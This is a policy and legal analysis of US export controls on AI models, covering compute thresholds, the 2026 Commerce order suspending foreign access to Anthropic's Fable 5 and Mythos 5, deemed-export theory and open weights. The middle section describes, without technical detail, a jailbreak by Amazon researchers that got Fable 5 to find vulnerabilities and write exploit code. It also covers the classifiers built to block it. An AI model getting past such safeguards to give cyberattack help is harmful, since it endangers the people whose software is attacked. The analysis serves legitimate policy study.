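A second method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed they achieve. That share is often around 40%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B.

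Under the hardware method, a data centre at the new limit of 12,000,000 TPP would take roughly ten and a half years to reach the old model threshold of 10^26 operations. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation that falls to 3 × 10^17, so reaching 10^26 takes about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds.

| Cluster | Peak 16-bit speed (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 at 40% utilisation |
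|---|---|---|
| At the data centre limit (758 H100s) | 7.5 × 10^17 | 10.5 years |
| 16,384 H100s | 1.6 × 10^19 | 6 months |
| 100,000 B200s | 2.25 × 10^20 | 13 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. TPP adjusts for the size of the numbers, but the count in 4E091 did not, so an 8-bit multiplication counted as much towards the threshold as a 16-bit one. Even so, a Chinese company renting just under the limit at a single data centre would need about five years to train a model that 4E091 would have covered, which makes the chip rule much the stricter of the two for frontier training.

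### Where a compute line works and where it fails

A major advantage of using training compute is that developers budget it before a large training run starts, so they know in advance whether the model will exceed the threshold. They can apply for a licence early or train a smaller model instead. The government can compare the figure a developer reports with its chip purchases and electricity use. Nobody has to test the model or agree on what counts as dangerous.

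Compute measures what went into a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 by November 2026, when BIS deleted the entry.

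The threshold in 4E091 could rise as open-weight models improved, but it could not fall. To give developers certainty, BIS specified that algorithmic improvements should not lower the figure for the compute needed to match those models. This is backwards for security, although a threshold that fell every few months would have been very hard to comply with. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework published by the think tank RAND, that once a frontier model has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it becomes cheaper and more actors find it worth acquiring. A fixed threshold therefore covers a shrinking share of the models that have the ability.

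Training compute also excludes the work a model does after training. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and users can run several copies on one problem and keep the best result. Two copies of the same weights therefore have the same training compute but can perform very differently, depending on how much computing power their users have. In principle, a rule could also count the recipient's computing power, but that is a fact about the customer and can change the day after the export.

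Distillation and fine-tuning are a further weakness. Thomson Reuters, the information company, built its Thomson models by continuing to train open-weight models from the Chinese Qwen family, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. It reports reaching frontier-level performance with no more than three dozen people and 368 B200 chips at a time. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than two years of 16-bit training to perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the minimum at which the result could have counted as a new model under 4E091, so a project like this would almost certainly have stayed exempt. The same exemption would have applied to a team with worse intentions, though it may well be right for legal research software.

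A compute threshold can also miss small specialised models. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a model that helps to design a virus may need far less compute than a good chatbot. ECCN 4E091 had no lower threshold for such models.

Despite these objections, compute is still quite a good way to identify the few developers training models larger than any before, and those models worried BIS most. But it is a poor way to determine which of many cheaper models have become as capable a year or two later.

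### Other ways to draw the line

A government could instead test what a model can do, name individual models, or regulate developers above a certain size. It could also use an existing temporary category in the EAR. The options differ most in how early a developer can find out that a rule applies to it.

| Basis | Who measures | When | Who can move the line | How a developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
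| Training compute | The developer | Before training | BIS, by amending the entry | Calculates it |
| Measured capability | Testers inside or outside government | Once there is a model to test | Whoever sets the tests | Sees the results |
| Named model | Nobody; officials decide | At any time | BIS, by sending another letter | Receives the letter |
| Size or spending | The developer's accountants | Usually once a year | The legislature, or an agency it authorises | Checks its accounts |
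| 0Y521 | The exporter, against a published description | From the date of publication | BIS, with the Defense and State Departments | Reads the Federal Register |

*Measured capability.* The executive order of June 2026 classifies a model as a "covered frontier model" based on what it can do. The order does not make such models subject to an export licence, but an export rule could use the same criterion. This would deal with most of the problems above. For example, a distilled model that can find flaws in banking software is as dangerous as the large model it learned from, and a rule based on a test of that skill would treat them alike.

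Using test results to decide which models are covered is difficult because the results depend on how hard the testers try. The same model may fail with a simple prompt and succeed with better tools or more time. Its abilities can also grow after the test, when someone writes better software around it. Testers therefore have to specify the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and update them often. If the tests concern weapons or hacking, the government may not want to publish them. A developer then cannot be sure whether its model is covered until the government decides, after the developer has already paid for the training. This uncertainty is tolerable under a voluntary scheme, but under a licensing rule it could delay a product for months.

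BIS can name a model in an is-informed letter telling the developer that the model needs a licence, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The developer then knows exactly which model is covered. This approach needs no definition of covered models, so developers can't design a model to fall outside one.

Companies that don't receive a letter learn little from it. A competitor with a similar model can't tell whether it will get one too, or what it could change to avoid one. Names also go out of date quickly, since developers release new versions every few months. Unless the letter also covers successors and fine-tuned variants, BIS has to keep issuing new ones. If it does cover them, someone has to decide how much a model may change before it counts as a different one, which requires the definition that BIS had avoided. Naming works best as an emergency measure. As a permanent system,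 it would give officials a great deal of discretion over individual companies.

A law could cover developers based on their size or spending, for example every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue or a certain budget for AI research. The figures come from ordinary accounts, and small companies can see that they are exempt. This test suits duties that fall on an organisation, such as publishing a safety plan or protecting staff who report problems.

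A test based on company size suits export control less well, because licences attach to items. The same weights would need a licence if a large company held them but not if a small one did, so a large developer could sell a model to a start-up that then sends it abroad. Coverage also depends on how the test measures size. A revenue test would cover Thomson Reuters, which has billions of dollars in sales but a tiny AI team. A test based on AI training spending might miss Thomson Reuters, and might also miss a well-organised group that fine-tunes open weights for a few million dollars.

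The 0Y521 series is a holding category in the EAR for items that are not yet on the control list but that the government wants to control quickly. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software is listed under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS can list an item only if the Defense and State Departments agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy justifies the control. The listing lasts a year, and BIS can normally extend it twice, a year at a time, while the United States asks its partners to adopt the same control. While an item is listed, exporting it to any country except Canada requires a licence.

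BIS has already used the series for AI. In January 2020 it listed software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. The description was narrow and specified the software's functions, including a graphical interface for marking objects. Most companies could tell from it that their products were not affected.

For model weights, 0Y521 would be more open than a letter, because BIS has to publish the description, and faster than negotiating a permanent entry with other countries. Its expiry date is useful because thresholds in this field go out of date quickly. But BIS would still have to write the definition itself, and would face the same choice between compute, capability and a list of names.

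### Thresholds in other laws and bills

Several laws and proposals that do not concern exports have also had to define a frontier model, and most of them start from compute:

- **Congress:** the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require government testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.
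- **California:** the state's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same figure, counts fine-tuning towards it, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.
- **European Union:** the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change the figure or designate models below it.

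Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, falls between these lines. It is above the European one and below the two American ones.

The legal consequences of crossing a compute threshold vary more than the thresholds themselves. A California developer whose model is just above 10^26 operations has to publish information about it. Under 4E091, the same developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in India, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. A badly set threshold would therefore mean some unnecessary paperwork under the California rule, but the loss of a market under 4E091. That is a reason to use compute to select a broad set of models for officials to examine, and to ask for evidence of what a model can do before refusing a licence.

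## Is letting a foreigner use a model the same as exporting it?

Between 12 and 30 June 2026, the US government treated letting a foreigner use a model as exporting it. The Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, even though the models never left the company's servers. Commerce withdrew the demand before a court could rule on it, so the legal question is still open.

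### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The general public could use Fable 5, but with "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got around them would probably still not get dangerous help.

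Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the White House heard about this, an administration official told Axios, the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, failed, and turned to export controls (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

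Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

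Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and the order applied to a Canadian on a work visa in Texas as well as to one in Toronto. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, HSF Kramer reports, so a similar order might not have to affect every user.

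On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter mentions, without elaborating, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for the two models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. This makes sense if the government was worried about unknown users, because it had the names of everyone on the list.

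Four days later Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

Anthropic had made several. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at the price of flagging more harmless coding work. It also promised the government:

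- early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- help in developing a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Lutnick's statement did not make the withdrawal conditional on any of these promises, so BIS could not enforce them as licence terms. Anthropic knows, though, that BIS can send another letter.

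### How serious was the flaw?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the government used export control reluctantly, as a last resort. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

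Anthropic described a technique close to routine maintenance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to having Fable 5 look through one particular program's code and repair its flaws. It adds that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

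The published evidence favours Anthropic in this dispute. Anthropic named the models it tested, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. The government has released no evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. According to S&P Global (2026), when members asked about BIS's own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

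Still, the company tested only whether this jailbreak gave anyone an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials may have worried more about the next jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model, and if Amazon's researchers could get past Fable 5's outer layer of protection, someone else might get further. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyberattack skills. But it says nobody had found one after thousands of hours of testing, and that monitoring and other defences would limit the damage. The government may know more than it has said about how much risk remained.

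### What an is-informed letter can do

Section 744.22 of the EAR, one of the two grounds in Lutnick's letter, requires a licence for exports to military-intelligence users, or for military-intelligence uses, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of such use, or of diversion to it. Other sections give BIS similar powers for other risks, such as weapons of mass destruction.

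BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern dealings with particular customers, that the government does not publish them, and that public restrictions often follow. The recipient can apply for licences through BIS's online portal, mentioning the letter in its application. HEAL Security reports that the requirement on Anthropic would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

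Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. The Commerce Department could thus impose the licence requirement alone, though it would normally consult those departments before granting a licence under it.

The most obvious legal weakness is that section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but Lutnick's letter used it to cover every foreign national, whatever they wanted the model for. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

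The government could answer that models can be diverted from any country. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a German address far more easily than move a server through Germany. That is a decent argument for covering customers in Germany, but a poor one for covering a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff, whom the company has interviewed and hired and can watch at work.

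The letter's other ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), has no list of countries. This part of ECRA provides for interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and it gives informing a person that a licence is required as one way to impose them. It fits the June letter much better, but the technology has to qualify. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the Act required before identifying the models as an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked what evidence the department had and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

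Both grounds let BIS require a licence for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, but neither makes any other activity count as one.

### "Release" and "deemed export"

The EAR also cover deemed exports, in which nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies to a "foreign person", which for individuals means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

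A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which means it must be revealed to a foreign person. This can happen through a spoken or written exchange, or when the person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to technology.

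The EAR expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run but people can barely understand. Under this exclusion, an American firm can let a foreign employee in Ohio run a controlled program without a deemed-export licence, as long as the employee doesn't see the source code or other controlled technology.

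### Weights, access or answers?

For Commerce to have been right, something in a conversation with Fable 5 must count as the export. The candidates are the model's weights, access to the running model, and the answers it gives. They lead to very different results for the people affected in June:

| Person | If weights are the export | If access is the export | If answers are the export |
|---|---|---|---|
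| Indian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who works directly with the weights | Licence needed | Licence needed | Only for answers containing controlled technology |
| French customer in Paris who types questions | No licence | Licence needed | Only for answers containing controlled technology |
| Canadian customer in Texas on a work visa | No licence | Licence needed | Only for answers containing controlled technology |
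| US citizen in Texas | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. BIS had taken a similar view in ECCN 4E091, which it never enforced. But a customer who types a question never receives the weights. A control on them would mostly affect foreign employees who handle them, and Rozenshtein says this could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce evidently saw the problem, because the 26 June letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, which meant giving up early on the part of the order with the strongest legal basis.

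A further difficulty is that the law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observes that the June letter does not specify which items the Anthropic models are necessary for. The paper also distinguishes controlling weights, as 4E091 did, from controlling "the model", which no earlier rule had attempted.

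*Access.* The theory that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as exporting it is the only one that matches what the government demanded. Anthropic might have argued that answering questions exports nothing, and that the letter, because it used the EAR's ordinary terms, did not stop it from serving foreign customers. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that argument with only 90 minutes to act. The second letter showed that Commerce had understood the first to cover access. In it, Lutnick wrote that trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5, and he lifted the licence requirement for an "export" to allow this.

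But several of BIS's own statements suggest that letting a foreigner use a model is not the same as exporting it. The 2009 and 2014 opinions left remote use of cloud services outside the EAR, provided that users received no code or controlled technology. A 2011 opinion found that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintained its systems. All three are still on BIS's website, and Mayer Brown says companies have relied on them widely. Using Fable 5 looks much like using the cloud software in those opinions, because the user sends and receives text but never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

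An agency can change its interpretation, and advisory opinions issued before modern chatbots do not settle the question. But a court would normally expect the agency to explain the change, and Mayer Brown reads the June letter as taking the power for granted without giving an argument for it.

Commerce's best argument would probably be distillation. A foreign company that can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers may eventually obtain much of what makes the model valuable. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with the object code rule. Under the EAR, giving a foreign employee object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to something like the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make access to a model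 one. The comparison, if anything, favours Commerce, because distillation produces a different model that behaves similarly and does not recover the original weights.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be technology under the EAR, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the argument about whether anything was released, since the user plainly receives the answer. It also addresses what officials feared. The control list covers certain hacking tools and related know-how, but it makes exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them. Much of what Anthropic says it saw in the Amazon report sounds like that kind of disclosure.

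However, this theory alone does not justify the June letter. Almost nothing that people ask a chatbot would produce a controlled answer, and Lutnick named two models without identifying any category of output. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not separate those answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The theory still seems the most promising basis for a narrower order that required a licence for specified kinds of cyber assistance but let Anthropic keep offering ordinary uses, such as translation, without one.

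Sanctions law would have been hard to use instead. It covers a broader range of dealings than the EAR, and the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But sanctions rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials" from such controls, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

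Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Legion is an American company with staff in Canada, and its software for lawyers relied on Fable 5. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop the administration from enforcing it (The Next Web, 2026). Its main claims were that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what ECRA and the emergency powers statute behind US sanctions allow (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

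Suing over the limits of the government's power was sensible because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A complaint that the order was unreasonable or badly explained would therefore have had little chance, but a court can less easily dismiss a complaint that Congress never gave BIS the power to issue the order.

No court decided the question. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That is an advocate's summary, but there is a real problem: a short order does its damage immediately and can end before a judge reaches the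 merits, so BIS could use the same theory again without ever having had to defend it. HSF Kramer advises businesses that negotiating may get faster results than litigation, as it did in June.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. If a model counts as such an item, BIS could then require a licence for a foreigner to use it over a network, even if the user received no technology. BIS could also regulate chip rental directly, whereas it now has to attach any requirement to the hardware.

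The Act would leave BIS to decide which models to control, for which countries and on what evidence, so an order as broad and unexplained as the June letter would still draw most of the same complaints. But it would matter much less whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it, because BIS could control access either way.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. Their reading is reasonable, because the House would have little reason to grant a power the agency already had. But only one chamber has passed the bill, and legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt. The House also voted five months before anyone tried to apply export controls to a chatbot.

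BIS's own behaviour is perhaps better evidence. If the agency were confident that letting a foreigner use an American system is an export, it could have said so in the November 2026 rule on remote computing instead of writing complicated provisions about data centres. It may have wanted to avoid a fight over cloud services, but its decision to control the hardware fits badly with the theory behind the June letter.

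### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On 26 June, the same day as the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

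No law required OpenAI to wait. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models before release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. People disagree about whether the United States now has such a requirement anyway.

Groups with quite different politics argue that the Trump administration has in effect created an approval or licensing system. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system, as its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The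 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created it. It adds that in early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary programme and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the same think tank wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

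The administration says the scheme is voluntary, and formally it is. A developer that ignores it breaks no rule, and BIS would have to take a further step to stop a release. The timing also does not prove that OpenAI gave way because of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it considered a staged launch the best route to wider availability.

Kessler weakened this defence more than any critic did. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to stray from the executive order's path are now aware of this. A company that hears this from the head of the licensing agency, a month after the shutdown of Fable 5, will reasonably act as if it needs the government's consent. "De facto licensing"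 seems a fair description, even if the evidence so far comes from two companies in one summer. The arrangement lacks much of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable, such as an application form, a published test and a written refusal that the applicant can appeal.

### A fast tool without published standards

Export law let the government act within hours, and there is a serious case for having such a tool. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the argument that a sweeping suspension is the conservative move if officials think a jailbreak has given foreigners access to dangerous abilities. Officials stop the export first and "adjudicate the technical merits later". Nobody can take back an answer once a user has it, and writing a regulation takes months. On this view, two and a half weeks without a new chatbot is a small loss in exchange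 for time to check.

The argument depends on someone doing the checking and on the company knowing what would satisfy them. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The House members asked whether the company had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, and what criteria would lead to the order being lifted. A temporary order could have addressed both points with little delay by stating the concern, setting an expiry date and specifying what evidence would end the order.

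Anthropic also objected that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, since every safeguard in the industry has gaps. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that a jailbreak-proof model can't be built for now and prefers layers of defence that make misuse harder. The government might reply that it never applied so strict a test, and that it acted because of the danger this model posed. That may be true, but only the government knows what test it applied.

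Publishing detailed tests of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers might train their models to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes classified tests for models and a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to find out whether they face a review. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak provides, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. Officials could adopt a similar scale and do the scoring themselves, since a company with a product to sell should not have the final say.

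Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this shows that the order was a punishment. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. A published standard would have protected the government as much as the company, because officials could have pointed to the test that Fable 5 failed.

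Londoño argues that the present arrangement is worse than a formal approval agency, which he also opposes. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration has to give reasons, hear objections and stay within limits that Congress sets. When a Republican congressman asked Kessler whether Congress should scrutinise his agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

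Few participants deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic says it should, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a power could work almost as quickly as an is-informed letter, without treating use by a customer in Texas as an export.

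## Can export law reach published, stolen or copied models?

Export licensing depends on an exporter applying for permission. A developer that publishes a model's weights, an employee who copies them to a laptop and a competitor that distils the model by training on its answers can all spread the model's abilities abroad without applying. US export law deliberately exempts publication. It adds little to the ordinary criminal law against theft, and it is poorly suited to distillation because the company that would need the licence is the victim.

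### Publishing the weights

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes "published" technology and software from the regulations. Unclassified material counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The control list and the rules on buyers and uses then no longer apply to it. If a Chinese military laboratory downloads Llama 3.1 405B from a public site, Meta has not made an export that BIS regulates.

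Some open-weight licences carry conditions, such as Meta's requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for separate permission. Such terms limit a few large companies' use of the weights more than they limit distribution, and BIS treated open weights as published when it left them out of ECCN 4E091. The practical reason Reddie gives for the omission is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication.

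The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that in June Anthropic could have relied on section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. That argument seems weak, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but did not give the public copies of it.

BIS could narrow the exclusion without Congress because the exclusion is only a regulation, and BIS has already made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code meets certain conditions. Files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun's frame also stay under the EAR. For controlled encryption software, the regulations also treat an upload as an export if foreigners can download the file.

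To control open weights, BIS would have to write a similar exception, create a new control list entry to replace 4E091 and treat an upload as an export. It could not apply the control country by country, because a public upload reaches every country at once. In practice, officials would decide whether a developer may publish at all, which raises a free speech problem.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software online, and two academics sued. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, was a mathematics student at Berkeley when the dispute began and wanted to publish a program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas. The court found that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior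 restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, the rules set no firm deadline for a final answer, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The judges said their ruling covered only source code, not all software. The decision is also not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

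Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even if most people cannot. The judges said courts should also take into account that code makes computers do things. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny, a test under which the government must show an important interest and may not restrict more speech than necessary. Because the export rules had changed, they sent the case back to the lower court without applying the test.

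The government can win under that test. In 2001 a New York appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

Model weights resemble object code, which *Bernstein* did not address, more than source code. Nobody writes them directly, and nobody can read 405 billion numbers as a programmer reads source code. Researchers do learn from studying weights, and other developers can learn something about how to build a model from a published one, but most people download weights to run them. The government would probably find a control on weights easier to defend than its old control on Bernstein's program, though neither encryption case is similar enough to settle the question.

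The procedure would be easier to attack. BIS has wide discretion over licences, and companies have little scope to challenge its decisions in court, so a licensing system for open weights could have much the same faults the judges found in *Bernstein*. A rule with a published threshold, a short deadline and an appeal to a judge would be much safer than a letter to one developer.

### Open weights from China

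The government would also have to show that the restriction achieves something, which is difficult when a foreign company offers a similar model as a free download. The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from China. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 brought a year's worth of unsettled policy arguments into a single news cycle.

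A US rule on publication would not stop Moonshot from releasing its models. BIS could revive its foreign direct product rule for weights, extend it to open models and claim authority over any that a Chinese company trained on US chips. But it could hardly enforce an order against uploading a file in Beijing, and copies would spread within hours. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a US response of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open-weight models. Those measures may affect which models Americans use, but they do not keep models from anyone abroad.

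If Congress or BIS wanted to penalise publication, the only sensible target would be the developer, and only before release, because pursuing thousands of people who downloaded a public file would be hopeless. Even then, a penalty makes sense only for a model clearly ahead of the free foreign ones. For any other model, it would punish an American company for publishing something the world could already get.

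### Stealing the weights

Several US laws already punish the theft of a closed model:

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant knowingly took a valuable secret, which its owner had taken reasonable steps to protect, to benefit someone else, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | An owner with poor security may have no legal secret |
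| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | The recipient may be a private start-up |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendant got information from a computer, or part of one, that they had no right to enter | Employees often have access already |
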